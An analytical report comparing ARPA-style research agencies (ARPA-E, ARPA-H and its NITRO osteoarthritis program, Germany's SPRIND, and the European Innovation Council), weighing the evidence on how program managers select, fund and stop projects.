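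Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference between the low-scoring projects and the other funded projects in publications, patent applications or signs of commercial progress, such as private investment or a product. But with only 165 projects, they could easily have missed one. Low-scoring projects were an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, with a margin of error of about 23 points. On one measure, projects whose lowest score was particularly low were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

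The larger problem is that Goldstein and Kearney had no results for the proposals ARPA-E rejected. Testing whether managers choose better than reviewers would require comparing the low-scoring proposals that ARPA-E funded with the high-scoring ones it rejected to make room for them. The high-scoring proposals that ARPA-E funded are a poor substitute, since the managers chose those too.

The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and Kearney invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. Even so, the evidence that managers used their discretion is strong, because it comes from the agency's own scores and decisions, though the evidence that they used it well is much weaker.

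### Comparisons with other funders and other startups

Two further studies used outside comparison groups. *Simultaneous pursuit of discovery and invention in the US Department of Energy* (2018), by Goldstein and Narayanamurti, compared ARPA-E's awards with similar ones from the department's Office of Science, which mostly supports fundamental research, and its applied offices, which improve existing technologies along planned routes. According to Azoulay and colleagues' summary, ARPA-E's awards led to patents at a higher rate than the others and to papers at an equal or higher rate. They were also more likely to produce both a patent and a paper.

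This is good evidence that ARPA-E sits between basic and applied research, but weaker evidence that the ARPA model makes research more productive. The offices have different goals and attract different applicants, and a team with a commercial adviser may file for more patents even if it hasn't invented more.

The other study, by Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and Anadón, compared startups that had ARPA-E funding with other cleantech startups. The ARPA-E startups did well on patents, but their business results were less encouraging. The title of the researchers' 2020 summary in *Nature Energy* warned that these companies might still be short of investment. Goldstein told Physics Today that critics assume high-risk projects will do worse than safer ones, and that it was important to know this wasn't the case.

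An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out startups that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. The objection is fair if the aim is to count every company ARPA-E helped create. But it doesn't explain why companies that already existed, and patented more than their peers, might still struggle to find investors to pay for the factories they need.

ARPA-E may also have picked startups that would have patented more anyway. Goldstein is an author on all four quantitative studies, so results from a second research group would be useful.

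### The second review, in 2026

The National Academies published another review in August 2026. In the announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation and Should Be Reliably Funded*, Lowry (2026) reports that companies with an ARPA-E award had increases in patents and further funding in the following years, compared with unsuccessful applicants.

This adds the rejected applicants missing from the earlier work on scores, though only for companies. But many rejected applicants had weak ideas, and a good manager would pick companies that were likely to do well anyway. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly lost would address this problem, but those applicants are hard to identify at ARPA-E because managers can ignore the scores, so there is no cutoff.

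Grist reports that the committee also found a "crowding in" effect for around 40 percent of grants, meaning that other companies tried to copy a technology once a startup had proved it could work. Such an effect would be one of the best arguments for public funding, since the first company can't collect the full benefit. But it is hard to establish, because rivals may already have been working on the same idea.

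The agency's impact figures need more caution. In March 2026 AAU (2026), a university association that advocates for ARPA-E, reported that the agency had provided $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects. AAU credited these projects with $15.2 billion in later private investment, 173 companies, 1,240 patents and 468 technology licenses. These figures are best treated as self-reported. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* attributes the same $15.2 billion to the Academies' review, so the two probably share a source and don't independently confirm the figure. Grist, also citing the review, gives higher totals of more than $20 billion in additional funding and more than 1,400 patents.

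Whichever total is right, dividing it by ARPA-E's spending doesn't give a return on public money. Investors might have put some of the total into the same companies without ARPA-E, and investment is a cost of developing a technology rather than proof that it works.

The review was also not fully independent. Congress requested it, but ARPA-E paid for it, and the National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. One advises an investment firm, and some of the firm's companies have received ARPA-E funding. The other used to work at ARPA-E and runs a division at a national laboratory where employees currently receive ARPA-E funding. The Academies decided that they needed both members' expertise.

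By 2026 ARPA-E could at least point to some substantial companies it had supported. Fervo, which drills deep wells to produce geothermal power, had ARPA-E support as early as 2019. It went public in 2026 and is making deals to supply Google's data centers. Form Energy makes iron-air batteries that store power for days, and X-energy builds small nuclear reactors. But Natron, which used ARPA-E money to develop sodium-ion batteries, shut down in 2025 after it couldn't find investors for a planned $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina.

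Natron failed at the stage where the 2020 startup study had suggested a gap. ARPA-E already had a program for this stage, SCALEUP, which gives earlier winners more money to make their technology ready for the market. The committee wants Congress to raise SCALEUP's budget from about $40 million to $120 million a year, on top of the agency's other funding.

This would move ARPA-E further from its original research. Its early projects mostly started at steps 2 to 4 on the nine-step scale that US agencies use to rate a technology's maturity. A recent $100 million round, SCALEUP Ready, is aimed at step 7 or 8, according to Research & Development World. Azoulay and colleagues thought the ARPA model suited young technologies, where a manager's judgment about an unproven idea matters most. Deciding whether to fund a pilot plant for a nearly finished product is closer to an investor's job.

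The committee's findings on hiring also bear on whether the agency still works as its founders intended. In 2017, 11 of the 32 managers on record had previously worked only in industry. Lowry reports that hiring has since shifted away from such people and toward people late in their careers and people from national laboratories. A large majority of managers have never worked at a startup. The committee recommended recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds and career stages, and measuring performance in a way that rewards risk-taking. It also asked ARPA-E to report more of what it learns from projects that miss their milestones.

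## ARPA-H: the model in health research

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) funds medical research for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Biden administration proposed it in 2021 and asked Congress for $6.5 billion. Congress provided $1 billion in March 2022. In December 2022, it passed a law that formally established the agency and added $1.5 billion for fiscal 2023.

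The argument for ARPA-H began with a complaint about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest federal funder of medical research, which awards most of its money through ordinary peer review. In a Congressional Research Service report, *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*, Sekar and Gallo (2023) point to some evidence that this process neglects risky projects, and that drug companies neglect them too. Administration officials named four kinds of project that they thought nobody was funding properly: those that were too risky or expensive, those that needed many organizations to work together, those that were too applied for universities, and those so broad that no single company could collect the full benefit. The Covid-19 vaccines strengthened the case, because DARPA had helped to fund the mRNA technology behind some of them.

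Still, health is an odd field for copying DARPA, since Azoulay and colleagues used drug development as their own example of a field that doesn't need the ARPA model. The administration's list partly answers this objection. The work before a drug's early trials needs funding, and companies have little reason to pay for a tool that all their competitors could use. If Azoulay and colleagues are right, ARPA-H can add the most in these two areas and much less on products close to market.

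### Inside or outside the NIH

The administration wanted to put the new agency inside NIH. It argued that the two had the same mission and that their scientists could collaborate more easily and avoid duplicating each other's work. Some members of Congress thought NIH was too cautious and feared that ARPA-H would become too cautious as well. In June 2022 the House passed a bill to make ARPA-H a separate agency within HHS. A Senate bill kept it inside NIH but put its headquarters outside the Washington area and barred its director from hiring anyone who had worked at NIH in the previous three years.

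The final law was a compromise that made ARPA-H part of NIH but had its director report to the health secretary instead of the head of NIH. The agency can't have offices on the NIH campus, must have offices in at least three parts of the country, and can hire recent NIH employees only as exceptions. It doesn't have to follow NIH's peer-review rules.

Renee Wegrzyn, a former DARPA program manager, was ARPA-H's first director until the Trump administration dismissed her in 2025. She said early on that being inside NIH helped because NIH handled computers and security checks while her team focused on hiring program managers. But it also made the agency's independence less clear. ARPA-H's first budget request went to Congress as part of NIH's, although the law calls for a separate one, and Sekar and Gallo asked how much control NIH's director would have in practice.

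### Hiring powers and "other transactions"

Congress let ARPA-H's director hire scientists outside civil-service law and pay them up to the U.S. president's salary. Program managers serve three-year terms that can be renewed once.

*Biomedical Research* (December 2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how ARPA-H was using these powers. By July 2024 ARPA-H had hired 118 people, including 66 scientific staff and 15 program managers. It had used its freedom over pay to put 46 of the 66 scientific staff on a pay plan outside the standard federal scale, but ARPA-H officials told GAO that they still struggled to compete with private-sector salaries.

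GAO's main criticism was that ARPA-H had no process for identifying the skills it would need. ARPA-H also hadn't checked whether its pay incentives worked, or whether its visits to historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions had helped it recruit a more diverse scientific staff, a goal it is supposed to pursue under the law. GAO made three recommendations, including that ARPA-H plan its workforce and use its personnel data to check its recruiting, and ARPA-H agreed with all of them.

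The number of program managers may matter more than the missing plan. With fifteen managers and a budget of $1.5 billion, ARPA-H had about $100 million a year per manager, compared with about $30 million at DARPA and $19 million at ARPA-E in 2017. ARPA-H was still hiring, and medical trials are expensive, but the model depends on managers knowing their teams' work in detail, which gets harder as each manager's budget grows.

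Congress also let ARPA-H sign "other transactions", which the law defines only as agreements other than procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. A procurement contract is for buying something under detailed purchasing rules. A grant supports a researcher's project and usually leaves her to run it, while a cooperative agreement gives the funder a larger part in the work. Most of the rules written for these three don't apply to other transactions, so the agency and the team can negotiate their own terms.

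For example, ARPA-H can be more flexible about who owns an invention. ARPA-H's *NITRO Frequently Asked Questions* also told applicants that no law required them to share the cost under an other transaction, whereas most ARPA-E teams have to. The agency could pay a fixed amount or cover a team's spending, with or without a contribution from the team. More important for the ARPA model, the agreement can include milestones and let the agency stop paying if the team misses them. A cooperative agreement can do this too, but an other transaction leaves more open to negotiation. Two teams in the same program may therefore be working under quite different terms, which makes ARPA-H harder to check from outside.

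### NITRO, from call to checkpoint

ARPA-H used these powers in its first program, Novel Innovations for Tissue Regeneration in Osteoarthritis (NITRO), which aims to make damaged joints heal themselves. Osteoarthritis breaks down the cartilage and bone in the joints of about 32 million Americans. No existing treatment reverses the damage, so doctors manage the pain until a surgeon replaces the joint with metal and plastic.

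The program manager, Ross Uhrich, opened the call in May 2023 and gave applicants about ten weeks to submit full proposals. Teams could work on injections that regrow bone and cartilage, on a replacement knee made of living tissue, or on both. The targets in ARPA-H's *Novel Innovations for Tissue Regeneration in Osteoarthritis (NITRO)* (2023) were precise and extremely ambitious:

- The injections had to return a joint at any stage of the disease to "Grade 0", meaning no sign of osteoarthritis, ideally with no more than one dose a year. At least 85 percent of patients had to regain full use of the joint within three months, with pain below 3 on a 10-point scale.
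- Each knee team had to make two implants to fit the individual patient, one from donor tissue in under 24 hours and one from the patient's own in under 30 days. At least 85 percent of patients had to regain full function within four to six weeks, and the knee had to stay stable for at least a year.

ARPA-H also wanted the treatments to cost at most a quarter of what osteoarthritis treatment costs now. Each team had to employ a full-time equity officer, and ARPA-H could drop a team that missed its equity targets, even if its science was going well.

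The timetable allowed 24 months to develop a treatment, 18 months for animal tests and regulatory paperwork, and 18 months for a first human trial. Teams would report monthly, whereas ARPA-E teams report quarterly. "If they aren't meeting our metrics, they won't continue in the program", Uhrich said in the Arthritis Foundation's *A Visionary Approach to OA*.

ARPA-H chose five teams in 2024, having set no limit on individual awards. The maximum award for Duke's team comes from Rehab Management. The maximums for the other four come from universities and a partner hospital: WashU's *Award of up to $31 million supports development of osteoarthritis treatment*, CU Boulder's *Major funding fuels osteoarthritis treatment collaboration* (2025), Evarts's *ARPA-H Awards Columbia Researchers Nearly $39M to Develop a Living Knee Replacement* (2024) and an announcement by University Hospitals (2024).

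| Lead university | Approach | Maximum award | In ARPA-H's April 2026 list of continuing teams? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | Drugs that a joint absorbs slowly | $33m | Yes |
| Washington University in St. Louis | "Smart cell" therapy | $31m | No |
| Colorado Boulder | Engineered materials | $39m | Yes |
| Columbia | Living knee in one integrated design | $38.95m | Yes |
| Case Western Reserve | Living knee in modules | $47.7m | No |

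The maximum awards add up to about $190 million, but ARPA-H will probably spend less. Colorado's maximum has since fallen to $33.5 million. Duke University reports an initial award of $13 million, with up to $12.5 million more for the next phase, though these figures may not include all its partners.

On April 6, 2026, ARPA-H announced that the Duke, Colorado and Columbia teams would go on to the second phase. It didn't mention the other two. This suggests that it stopped funding them, but the agency didn't confirm that in the announcement or give a reason. In *Can This “Living Knee” Revolutionize Joint Replacement?*, Columbia University Irving Medical Center calls Columbia's team the first of the knee teams to win approval, so Case Western could still follow.

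ARPA-H's contracts make it easier to stop a team. Case Western's team was to receive $20.4 million at first, and the remaining $27.3 million only if it met milestones. Under a phased contract like this, the money stops at the checkpoint unless the agency decides to continue, whereas at ARPA-E a manager has to step in to end a project early. If both unnamed teams are no longer in the program, NITRO has lost two of its five teams, a much larger share than ARPA-E ended early in its first years. One program is too few to show that ARPA-H is generally stricter, but it suggests that the default in a contract matters as much as the manager's formal power to end it.

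The checkpoint was fairly modest. For the injections, the call asked only for results in the laboratory or in small animals. The decision that ARPA-H formally calls "Go/No-Go" comes a year into the second phase and requires results in large animals. When the program began, researchers didn't agree on which large animal best models the human disease, so ARPA-H organized a symposium to choose one.

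The early results are promising but hard to judge. ARPA-H reports that teams regrew cartilage and bone in animals with osteoarthritis, and CU Boulder (2026) reports that its treatments prompted joints to repair themselves within weeks. ARPA-H's announcement didn't include how many animals recovered or how completely. Columbia has a prototype of its knee and is only now starting preclinical tests.

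ARPA-H also said NITRO was on an "accelerated path", with human trials about 18 months away. That would put them in late 2027, roughly when the original timetable had them starting, 42 months after the awards. This is earlier than the 2028 date ARPA-H gave when it chose the teams, but Columbia still expects to start in 2028. So NITRO looks roughly on schedule rather than ahead of it, which is respectable for a program this ambitious.

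Uhrich was still running the program in April 2026, almost three years after he launched it, whereas many ARPA-E projects changed managers partway through. ARPA-H's longer maximum term could let him stay until about 2029, when the first human trials should finish. That would make it much easier to hold him responsible for the outcome.

### Overlap, slow trials and measures of success

Critics worried from the start that ARPA-H would fund work that other agencies already support. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H behind on efforts to prevent duplicative research, GAO says* reports ARPA-H's answer that NIH's research is "curiosity-driven" while its own is "use-driven". This reply is weak because NIH also funds applied work, and Congress has spent years encouraging it to do more, partly through a center for turning laboratory findings into treatments.

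A better safeguard is for agencies to tell each other what they are funding. The law requires a committee of federal agencies for this purpose. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Biomedical Research* (February 2024), GAO examined how ARPA-H and other parts of HHS avoid duplication. It found that ARPA-H had not yet finalized the committee's charter, and recommended that the charter spell out how members would share information. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO stood by its recommendation. The problem looks manageable, since GAO had found that ARPA-E, which faced the same worry, checks for overlap while designing its programs. Some overlap can be useful if a second agency tries a different approach to the same disease.

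Slow regulation and trials are a harder problem, because a program manager can't set the pace of either. ARPA-H responds by involving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) early. NITRO teams had to prepare for two meetings with the FDA during the first phase, and ARPA-H invited FDA staff to the symposium on animal models. ARPA-H also helps teams plan how to sell their treatments, and all three continuing teams now have a company to sell them.

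Early meetings can prevent wasted work, but they can't shorten the time it takes to see whether a treatment lasts. Columbia wants its living knee to last a lifetime. Metal and plastic implants typically last 15 to 20 years, so an 18-month trial can't show that a living knee would last longer. After that trial, a company would still have to pay for larger ones, regulators would have to decide whether to approve the knee, and insurers would have to decide whether to cover it.

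The same delay makes it hard to say what would count as success for the agency. Sekar and Gallo (2021) raised this question in a briefing for Congress before ARPA-H existed. ARPA-H addresses it by setting measurable targets for each program and, according to the agency's outline of its model, stopping teams whose results fall short. A project graduates, according to the same outline, "when the challenge is solved". But NITRO teams leave the program after a first human trial, which mainly tests safety. A team could therefore meet every target in its contract before anyone knows whether its treatment works for most patients.

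Congress required an outside evaluation of ARPA-H by the National Academies within five years, by the end of 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §290c*, a summary of the founding law. Even if NITRO keeps to its schedule, its first human trials will have been running for only a few months by then.

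## SPRIND: a German agency under public-finance rules

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) is a limited company in Leipzig whose only shareholder is the federal government. The government decided to create it in August 2018, according to Fraunhofer ISI's *Evaluation of the technical supervision of the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovations*, and founded it in December 2019. Its budget rose from €14 million in 2019 to about €220 million in 2024. Congress gave ARPA-H freedom over hiring and contracts almost from the start, but SPRIND spent its first four years under the usual rules for public money before it got its own law.

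The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the German government, had recommended such an agency in 2018. EFI thought that Germany was good at improving existing products but that its research seldom led to entirely new businesses. SPRIND's job is to find and fund "Sprunginnovationen" (leap innovations), which change whole markets, as penicillin and the Internet did.

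Much of the public evidence about SPRIND comes from an official evaluation, which Berghäuser, Stolz and colleagues (2025) summarize in *Evaluation der SPRIND GmbH*. The government released the full report in June 2026 as an annex to *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), its answer to 37 questions from the opposition party AfD.

### From an idea to a validation contract

ARPA-E might hire the materials scientist with the idea for kilnless cement to design a program around it and fund other people's laboratories. If she lived in Germany, SPRIND would treat her as an applicant. It accepts ideas from any field at any time of year, and its staff would decide whether hers could be a breakthrough.

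An applicant to SPRIND fills in a form with 15 questions. An analyst reviews it, then an innovation manager, and then a committee that SPRIND calls the "Board of Trüffelschwein" (truffle pig). The board consists of the agency's directors and innovation managers. It needs only a simple majority to decide, though by the time of the evaluation every vote on a proposal had produced a clearer majority than that. Innovation managers can also look for ideas themselves, but these have to pass through the same steps.

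If the board approved an applicant's idea, SPRIND would give her a validation contract, usually for six to nine months, to find out whether the idea could work. In 2024 the contract could be worth up to €221,000. Above that, European procurement law would have required an open tender, and another company could have won the contract to develop her idea. She could change her plan during the contract, and SPRIND wouldn't hold it against her if the idea failed.

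By autumn 2024 SPRIND had received about 2,100 proposals and awarded 90 of these contracts. Applicants told the evaluators the process was quick and simple. The time from proposal to contract fell from almost nine months in 2020–21 to between five and six months in 2022–23. Some applicants said a contract made investors take them more seriously, because their project was "SPRIND-approved".

### Why SPRIND had to found companies

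SPRIND found it harder to support a project after a successful validation. European state-aid law limits how far a government can subsidize a company, and until the end of 2023 SPRIND couldn't buy a stake in an existing company. To work around this, it would found a new company, own all of it, and finance it with a federal loan for up to five years.

The scientist could then have run the new subsidiary as an employee who had to follow instructions, while her own firm remained separate. The subsidiary would have owned any inventions it made. It wasn't allowed to do business, so she couldn't have sold a trial batch to find out whether builders wanted the cement. To take the technology out of the subsidiary, she would have had to pay several times the loan, a condition that also came from state-aid law. One inventor turned SPRIND down because he didn't think he could raise that much after five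 years.

Setting up a subsidiary was also slow. SPRIND's supervisory board had to agree, the inventor had to negotiate over patents, and the company had to apply for its loan. This took about six to nine months, a long time for a startup running out of money. The subsidiary then had to plan its spending by calendar year and follow public procurement rules. It also had to pay its staff on the public-sector scale, or justify each exception, because German budget law generally bars publicly funded bodies from paying better than the government does.

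Some founders still liked the arrangement. It gave them more money, for longer, than an early investor would have, and SPRIND handled much of their bookkeeping and legal work. One said that several companies had tried to take over his project before it came under SPRIND's protection.

Berghäuser and colleagues nevertheless judged the subsidiaries, a workaround for state-aid law, rather unsuitable for their purpose, because they turned potential startups into research companies with no customers. They recommended keeping subsidiaries only for a few special cases, such as technical infrastructure. By then SPRIND had founded 14 subsidiaries, 13 of them active, and they employed nearly three-quarters of its roughly 300 staff.

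### What the Freedom Act changed

Parliament responded with the *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), the SPRIND Freedom Act, dated 22 December 2023. Its main changes were these:

- **Funding decisions.** Section 1 entrusts SPRIND itself with finding, validating and funding possible breakthroughs. It can now award public funding in its own right, including research grants and grants for founding a company.
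- **Equity.** SPRIND can buy stakes in existing companies, and it has also begun to offer convertible loans, which can turn into shares later.
- **Large stakes.** The finance ministry has to consent before SPRIND takes more than 25 percent of a company, and a disputed case can take three months. Several experts wanted a limit of four weeks.
- **Ministry supervision.** Section 2 limits the research ministry's supervision. Under the contract that accompanies the Act, the ministry doesn't check individual funding decisions in advance, but it can demand a report on any of them.
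- **Unspent money.** The bill allowed SPRIND to carry part of its funds into the next year. In a written statement to the Bundestag, its director, Rafael Laguna, called this flexibility urgently needed.
- **Review.** Section 7 requires an evaluation of the ministry's supervision.

The power to buy stakes matters most for the cement scientist. She could keep her company, sell her product and bring in private investors, with SPRIND as a shareholder. SPRIND always invests alongside others, usually with the same rights as the leading private investor. Several inventors who had rejected a subsidiary told the evaluators they were very interested in the new options.

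SPRIND has used the new powers, though on a modest scale. According to the German government, its equity investments rose from €5 million in 2024 to €13 million in 2025, and its convertible loans from €12.5 million to €20.2 million. The 25 percent rule has mattered less than the experts feared, since by June 2026 SPRIND had made no investment that needed the finance ministry's consent. SPRIND may have kept its stakes small to avoid needing consent, but early investors often take small stakes anyway.

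Pay changed less, at least at first. In March 2024, about three months after the Act took effect, SPRIND and its subsidiaries still paid roughly 85 percent of their staff on terms similar to the public-sector agreement.

### Challenges: competitions with eliminations

SPRIND most resembles DARPA in its Challenges, competitions in which the agency sets the goal. A Challenge usually has two or three stages. A shorter, cheaper version is called a "Funke" (spark).

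Teams have six to eight weeks to apply. SPRIND's staff shortlist teams, who then present their plans to an outside jury of about six people from science, industry and investment. The jury decides immediately afterwards, and the winners have a signed contract within days. At the end of each stage, the remaining teams report their results, reapply and present again, and the jury decides who continues. Between 20 and 70 teams applied to each Challenge from 2020 to 2023. SPRIND admitted 77 teams in total to the nine competitions it had started by the end of 2024.

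SPRIND pays teams through "pre-commercial procurement", in which a government buys research on a product that doesn't exist yet, rather than through grants. Teams keep their patents, can spend the money as they see fit and avoid most of the paperwork of a German research grant. SPRIND controls its spending mainly by eliminating teams between stages. Suppose nine teams get €500,000 each in the first stage, four get €1 million each in the second, and two get €2 million each in the third. The competition would cost €12.5 million, compared with €31.5 million if all nine teams stayed to the end.

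The first Challenge, which began in November 2021 and had three stages, aimed to develop broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses, including ones that haven't appeared yet. Jurors were hard to find because the right experts were busy with Covid-19. Teams later rated the jury's composition and feedback only about 3 out of 5, and they rated the openness of the selection no higher. Later Challenges got higher ratings, so SPRIND may have learned from the first one, though each had few teams.

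The antivirals Challenge accounts for 2.96 percent of all funding SPRIND had committed by April 2026. The German federal government put SPRIND's investments at €401 million as of the end of 2025. If that figure is cumulative, the Challenge cost roughly €12 million.

Investors might also not fund the antivirals teams even if their drugs worked, because a company can't count on selling a drug for a pandemic that may never come. SPRIND had no in-house buyer like DARPA's and had to try to create one, so it started an initiative for an advance market commitment, a promise to buy or subsidize a product once somebody has developed it. It also did well in a University of Chicago competition on this problem. Up to 2026, SPRIND's only income from outside the federal budget was about €250,000 from a competition at that university.

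### What the evaluators could and couldn't find out

The research ministry commissioned the evaluation, which ran from August 2023 to December 2024. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI) carried it out with the consultancy Technopolis and a law firm. They studied internal documents, surveyed SPRIND's staff and the Challenge teams, and interviewed inventors, outside experts and members of the supervisory board.

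Their overall verdict was favorable. They found that SPRIND works faster and more flexibly than other German public funders and fills a gap. They praised the validation contracts and the Challenges. They recommended juries with broader expertise and more help for teams after a Challenge, and they wanted the ministry to supervise only what the supervisory board doesn't already cover.

The survey of Challenge teams is the most detailed evidence. Of 83 team leaders, 56 gave usable answers, including some who had already been eliminated. Ninety-six percent rated Challenges as good or fairly good for funding breakthroughs. More than 70 percent said taking part had made their technology more mature, and about half said it had made them more attractive to investors. Only 62 percent rated the transparency of the selection process positively, and 28 percent considered the goal unrealistic in the time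 allowed. The evaluators didn't mind this last result, because they thought a Challenge for breakthroughs should aim very high.

These answers are good evidence that SPRIND is pleasant to deal with, but much weaker evidence that it produces breakthroughs, because the teams were judging a program that paid them and nobody surveyed the teams it had rejected. The evaluators acknowledged a likely positive bias. Their brief also excluded assessing individual projects or their effects, so they couldn't say whether SPRIND had chosen good projects. The government could have asked for more, such as a comparison of Challenge applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected.

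Fraunhofer ISI was running a pilot program on patents with SPRIND at the time, so it was also not a complete outsider. The full report mentions the program but doesn't discuss it as a possible conflict of interest.

The evaluators worried most about political influence, because ministers can easily send their favorite projects to an agency open to every subject. Ministries had already commissioned some Challenges. SPRIND can refuse such requests, but ministries hold three seats on its supervisory board, which has up to ten members. Science Business (2025), in *Germany’s Sprind innovation agency*, also reported lingering questions about SPRIND's independence from politicians.

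The latest evaluation dates from November 2025 and covers the ministry's supervision, as the Freedom Act required. According to the AfD's question to the government, the evaluation concluded that the supervision was unnecessary because it had no discernible benefit. The federal government neither accepted nor rejected this conclusion, but replied that the ministry and SPRIND were drafting "principles of cooperation".

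### What the figures from 2026 add

By the end of April 2026, SPRIND had funded 314 projects. It had given no further money to 172 of them after concluding that the hoped-for breakthrough wouldn't happen. Yet outside the Challenges, it had broken off funding for only three projects, which had missed milestones and other obligations. All three continued without SPRIND.

These numbers are consistent because most of SPRIND's contracts are short. A validation contract ends after some months unless the agency decides to fund more work, so managers seldom have to stop a project midway. Counting terminated projects would therefore make SPRIND look much more lenient than it is. ARPA-H's phased contracts work similarly.

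SPRIND also surveyed its teams in December 2025. Of 235 teams, 162 replied, and 81 reported revenue, which totaled about €71 million that year. The teams also reported about €2.80 in private investment for every euro of public money. Successful teams may have been more willing to answer, and some would have found investors without SPRIND. Since the start of 2026, new contracts have required teams to keep reporting after their funding ends, which should make later surveys more reliable.

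The indicators that SPRIND reports to its supervisory board are less useful for judging its results. Those such as the number of proposals, the share processed on time and the number of Challenges measure the agency's activity. Another indicator is the share of proposals with breakthrough potential, which has a target of 3 percent. The evaluators warned that such a target could tempt staff to judge proposals generously. The share has since risen from 4.4 percent in 2024 to 16.7 percent in 2025. SPRIND had already beaten the target every year since 2021, so the target probably didn't cause the rise. The proposals could have improved, or SPRIND could have lowered its standard for judging them.

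The same figures point to a bottleneck, which is a serious problem for an agency that promotes itself as fast. Proposals rose from 447 in 2024 to 686 in 2025, while the share that SPRIND processed as planned fell from 78 to 63.8 percent, against a target of 80 percent.

The German government has not calculated SPRIND's return on investment. It argues, reasonably, that standard financial methods would undervalue innovations that take many years to pay off. SPRIND's supervisory board likewise aims for benefits to the whole economy rather than private returns. But the government also wrote that it had no doubt about its approach to funding, given the research literature. Azoulay and colleagues, whom the evaluators cite, are far less certain about the ARPA model.

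### Little money for AI, and no clear case of AI safety

Energy and medicine account for half of SPRIND's committed funding. The three competitions most clearly about AI, on composite learning, deepfakes and new concepts for frontier AI, together account for about 1.5 percent. Software projects, some of which may also involve AI, account for another 4.3 percent.

The deepfake competition comes closest to AI safety. This two-stage Funke on detecting and preventing faked media began in November 2024. Its 0.78 percent share would be roughly €3 million, on the same assumption about the total. Such work protects people from the misuse of AI, but it doesn't address the central problem of AI safety research, which is whether an AI system will do what its developers intend.

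None of the competitions in the government's breakdown is explicitly about AI safety. The software category could include a relevant project, but SPRIND doesn't appear to have made the subject a priority. SPRIND might also have struggled to judge such proposals, since people the evaluators interviewed said it still lacked suitable experts in AI.

### Whether its managers are program managers

SPRIND's innovation managers have some of a program manager's duties but few of the individual powers.

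| | ARPA-style program manager | SPRIND innovation manager |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Designs a program and persuades superiors to back it | Helps to design Challenges; otherwise mostly responds to applicants' ideas |
| Choosing teams | Can overrule reviewers | Votes on proposals as one member of a board; an outside jury chooses Challenge teams |
| Redirecting money | Can move it from one team to another | In a Challenge, depends on the jury's decisions after each stage |
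| Stopping work | Can end a project early | Shares the decision on whether to continue; the jury eliminates Challenge teams |
| Time in the job | Usually three to five years | Two years at first, normally followed by a permanent contract |

The last row shows nearly the opposite of DARPA's practice. SPRIND's staff can build up experience and see long projects through, but the agency doesn't get a steady supply of newcomers.

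The Freedom Act moved power from the ministries to SPRIND, which then divided it among boards and juries. This is sensible for an agency that considers everything from batteries to tissue engineering, because no single manager could judge all of it. But it also makes SPRIND less likely than ARPA-E to fund a proposal that one manager loves and the others doubt.

A German program manager would fit best in SPRIND's Challenges, where the agency already sets the goal and can drop teams that fall behind. SPRIND would have to let that manager choose the teams, with the jury as an adviser. Even then, the manager would not control most of the agency's money, because Challenges and Funken together make up only about 15 percent of its committed funding.

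## Program managers inside existing funders: the European Innovation Council and Japan

The European Union and Japan both added program managers to existing funding systems instead of founding separate agencies for them. The systems kept most of their earlier methods for choosing projects.

The European Innovation Council (EIC) funds new technology and startups, with a budget of more than €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. It is part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, and answers to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its Pathfinder scheme pays for early research, its Transition scheme helps teams bring results closer to the market, and its Accelerator scheme gives startups grants and buys stakes in them.

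Outside experts led by Lars Frolund of MIT and Denmark's Innovation Fund proposed that the EIC have program managers. They recommended DARPA and ARPA-E as models for Pathfinder, according to SwissCore's *Experts recommend DARPA model for EIC Pathfinder*. In their report to the European Commission, they wrote that a "hands-on" EIC would need management designed for the purpose and a new attitude to risk. In June 2020, Iordanis Arzimanoglou became the first manager with his own field, health and biotechnology. The EIC later doubled the number of managers from four to eight (European Innovation Council, 2022), and by 2024 it had ten.

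### What an EIC manager can decide

If the materials scientist with the idea for kilnless cement took one of these jobs, she could propose the subject as a Pathfinder Challenge, a call for research toward a set goal. But her superiors would have to endorse it, and the Commission adopts the annual work program that sets out the EIC's funding. DARPA's managers need approval too, so this step alone doesn't make the EIC very different.

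The larger difference is in how projects are selected. The European Innovation Council's *About EIC Programme Managers* describes how managers and outside evaluators together choose a set of projects that can work with one another. According to Science Business, managers oversee how these portfolios are built from highly ranked bids. A manager could therefore argue for funding two rival ways of making cement, or against funding five teams with nearly the same method.

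An EIC program manager has a say in how the projects fit together, but much less in whether to take a risk on an idea that divides reviewers. If two reviewers scored a proposal 5 and a third scored it 1, an ARPA-E manager could fund it whatever its average. At the EIC, if the third reviewer's score kept the proposal out of the top group, the program manager would have no obvious way to bring it back.

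Once the projects begin, the program manager can lead the teams in drawing up a shared plan that includes joint work on data or market analysis. She can also introduce them to investors and help them get small "booster" grants. This resembles the connecting work that Fuchs observed at DARPA, and it needs few formal powers.

In the Transition and Accelerator schemes, managers only observe the juries and offer technical advice. Most of the EIC's money goes out through open calls, in which applicants choose the subject. So even if managers controlled every Challenge, they would shape only a small part of the EIC's spending.

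### Up to 300 projects each

Michiel Scheffer, the president of the EIC's board, told Science Business that each of the ten managers oversees between 20 and 300 projects. He called the ratio potentially "quite problematic", which seems to understate the problem. ARPA-E's managers meet every team once a quarter. At that rate, a manager with 300 projects would have 1,200 meetings a year, or about five every working day. She couldn't know the work well enough to rewrite a milestone, and she would probably learn from written reports that a project was failing.

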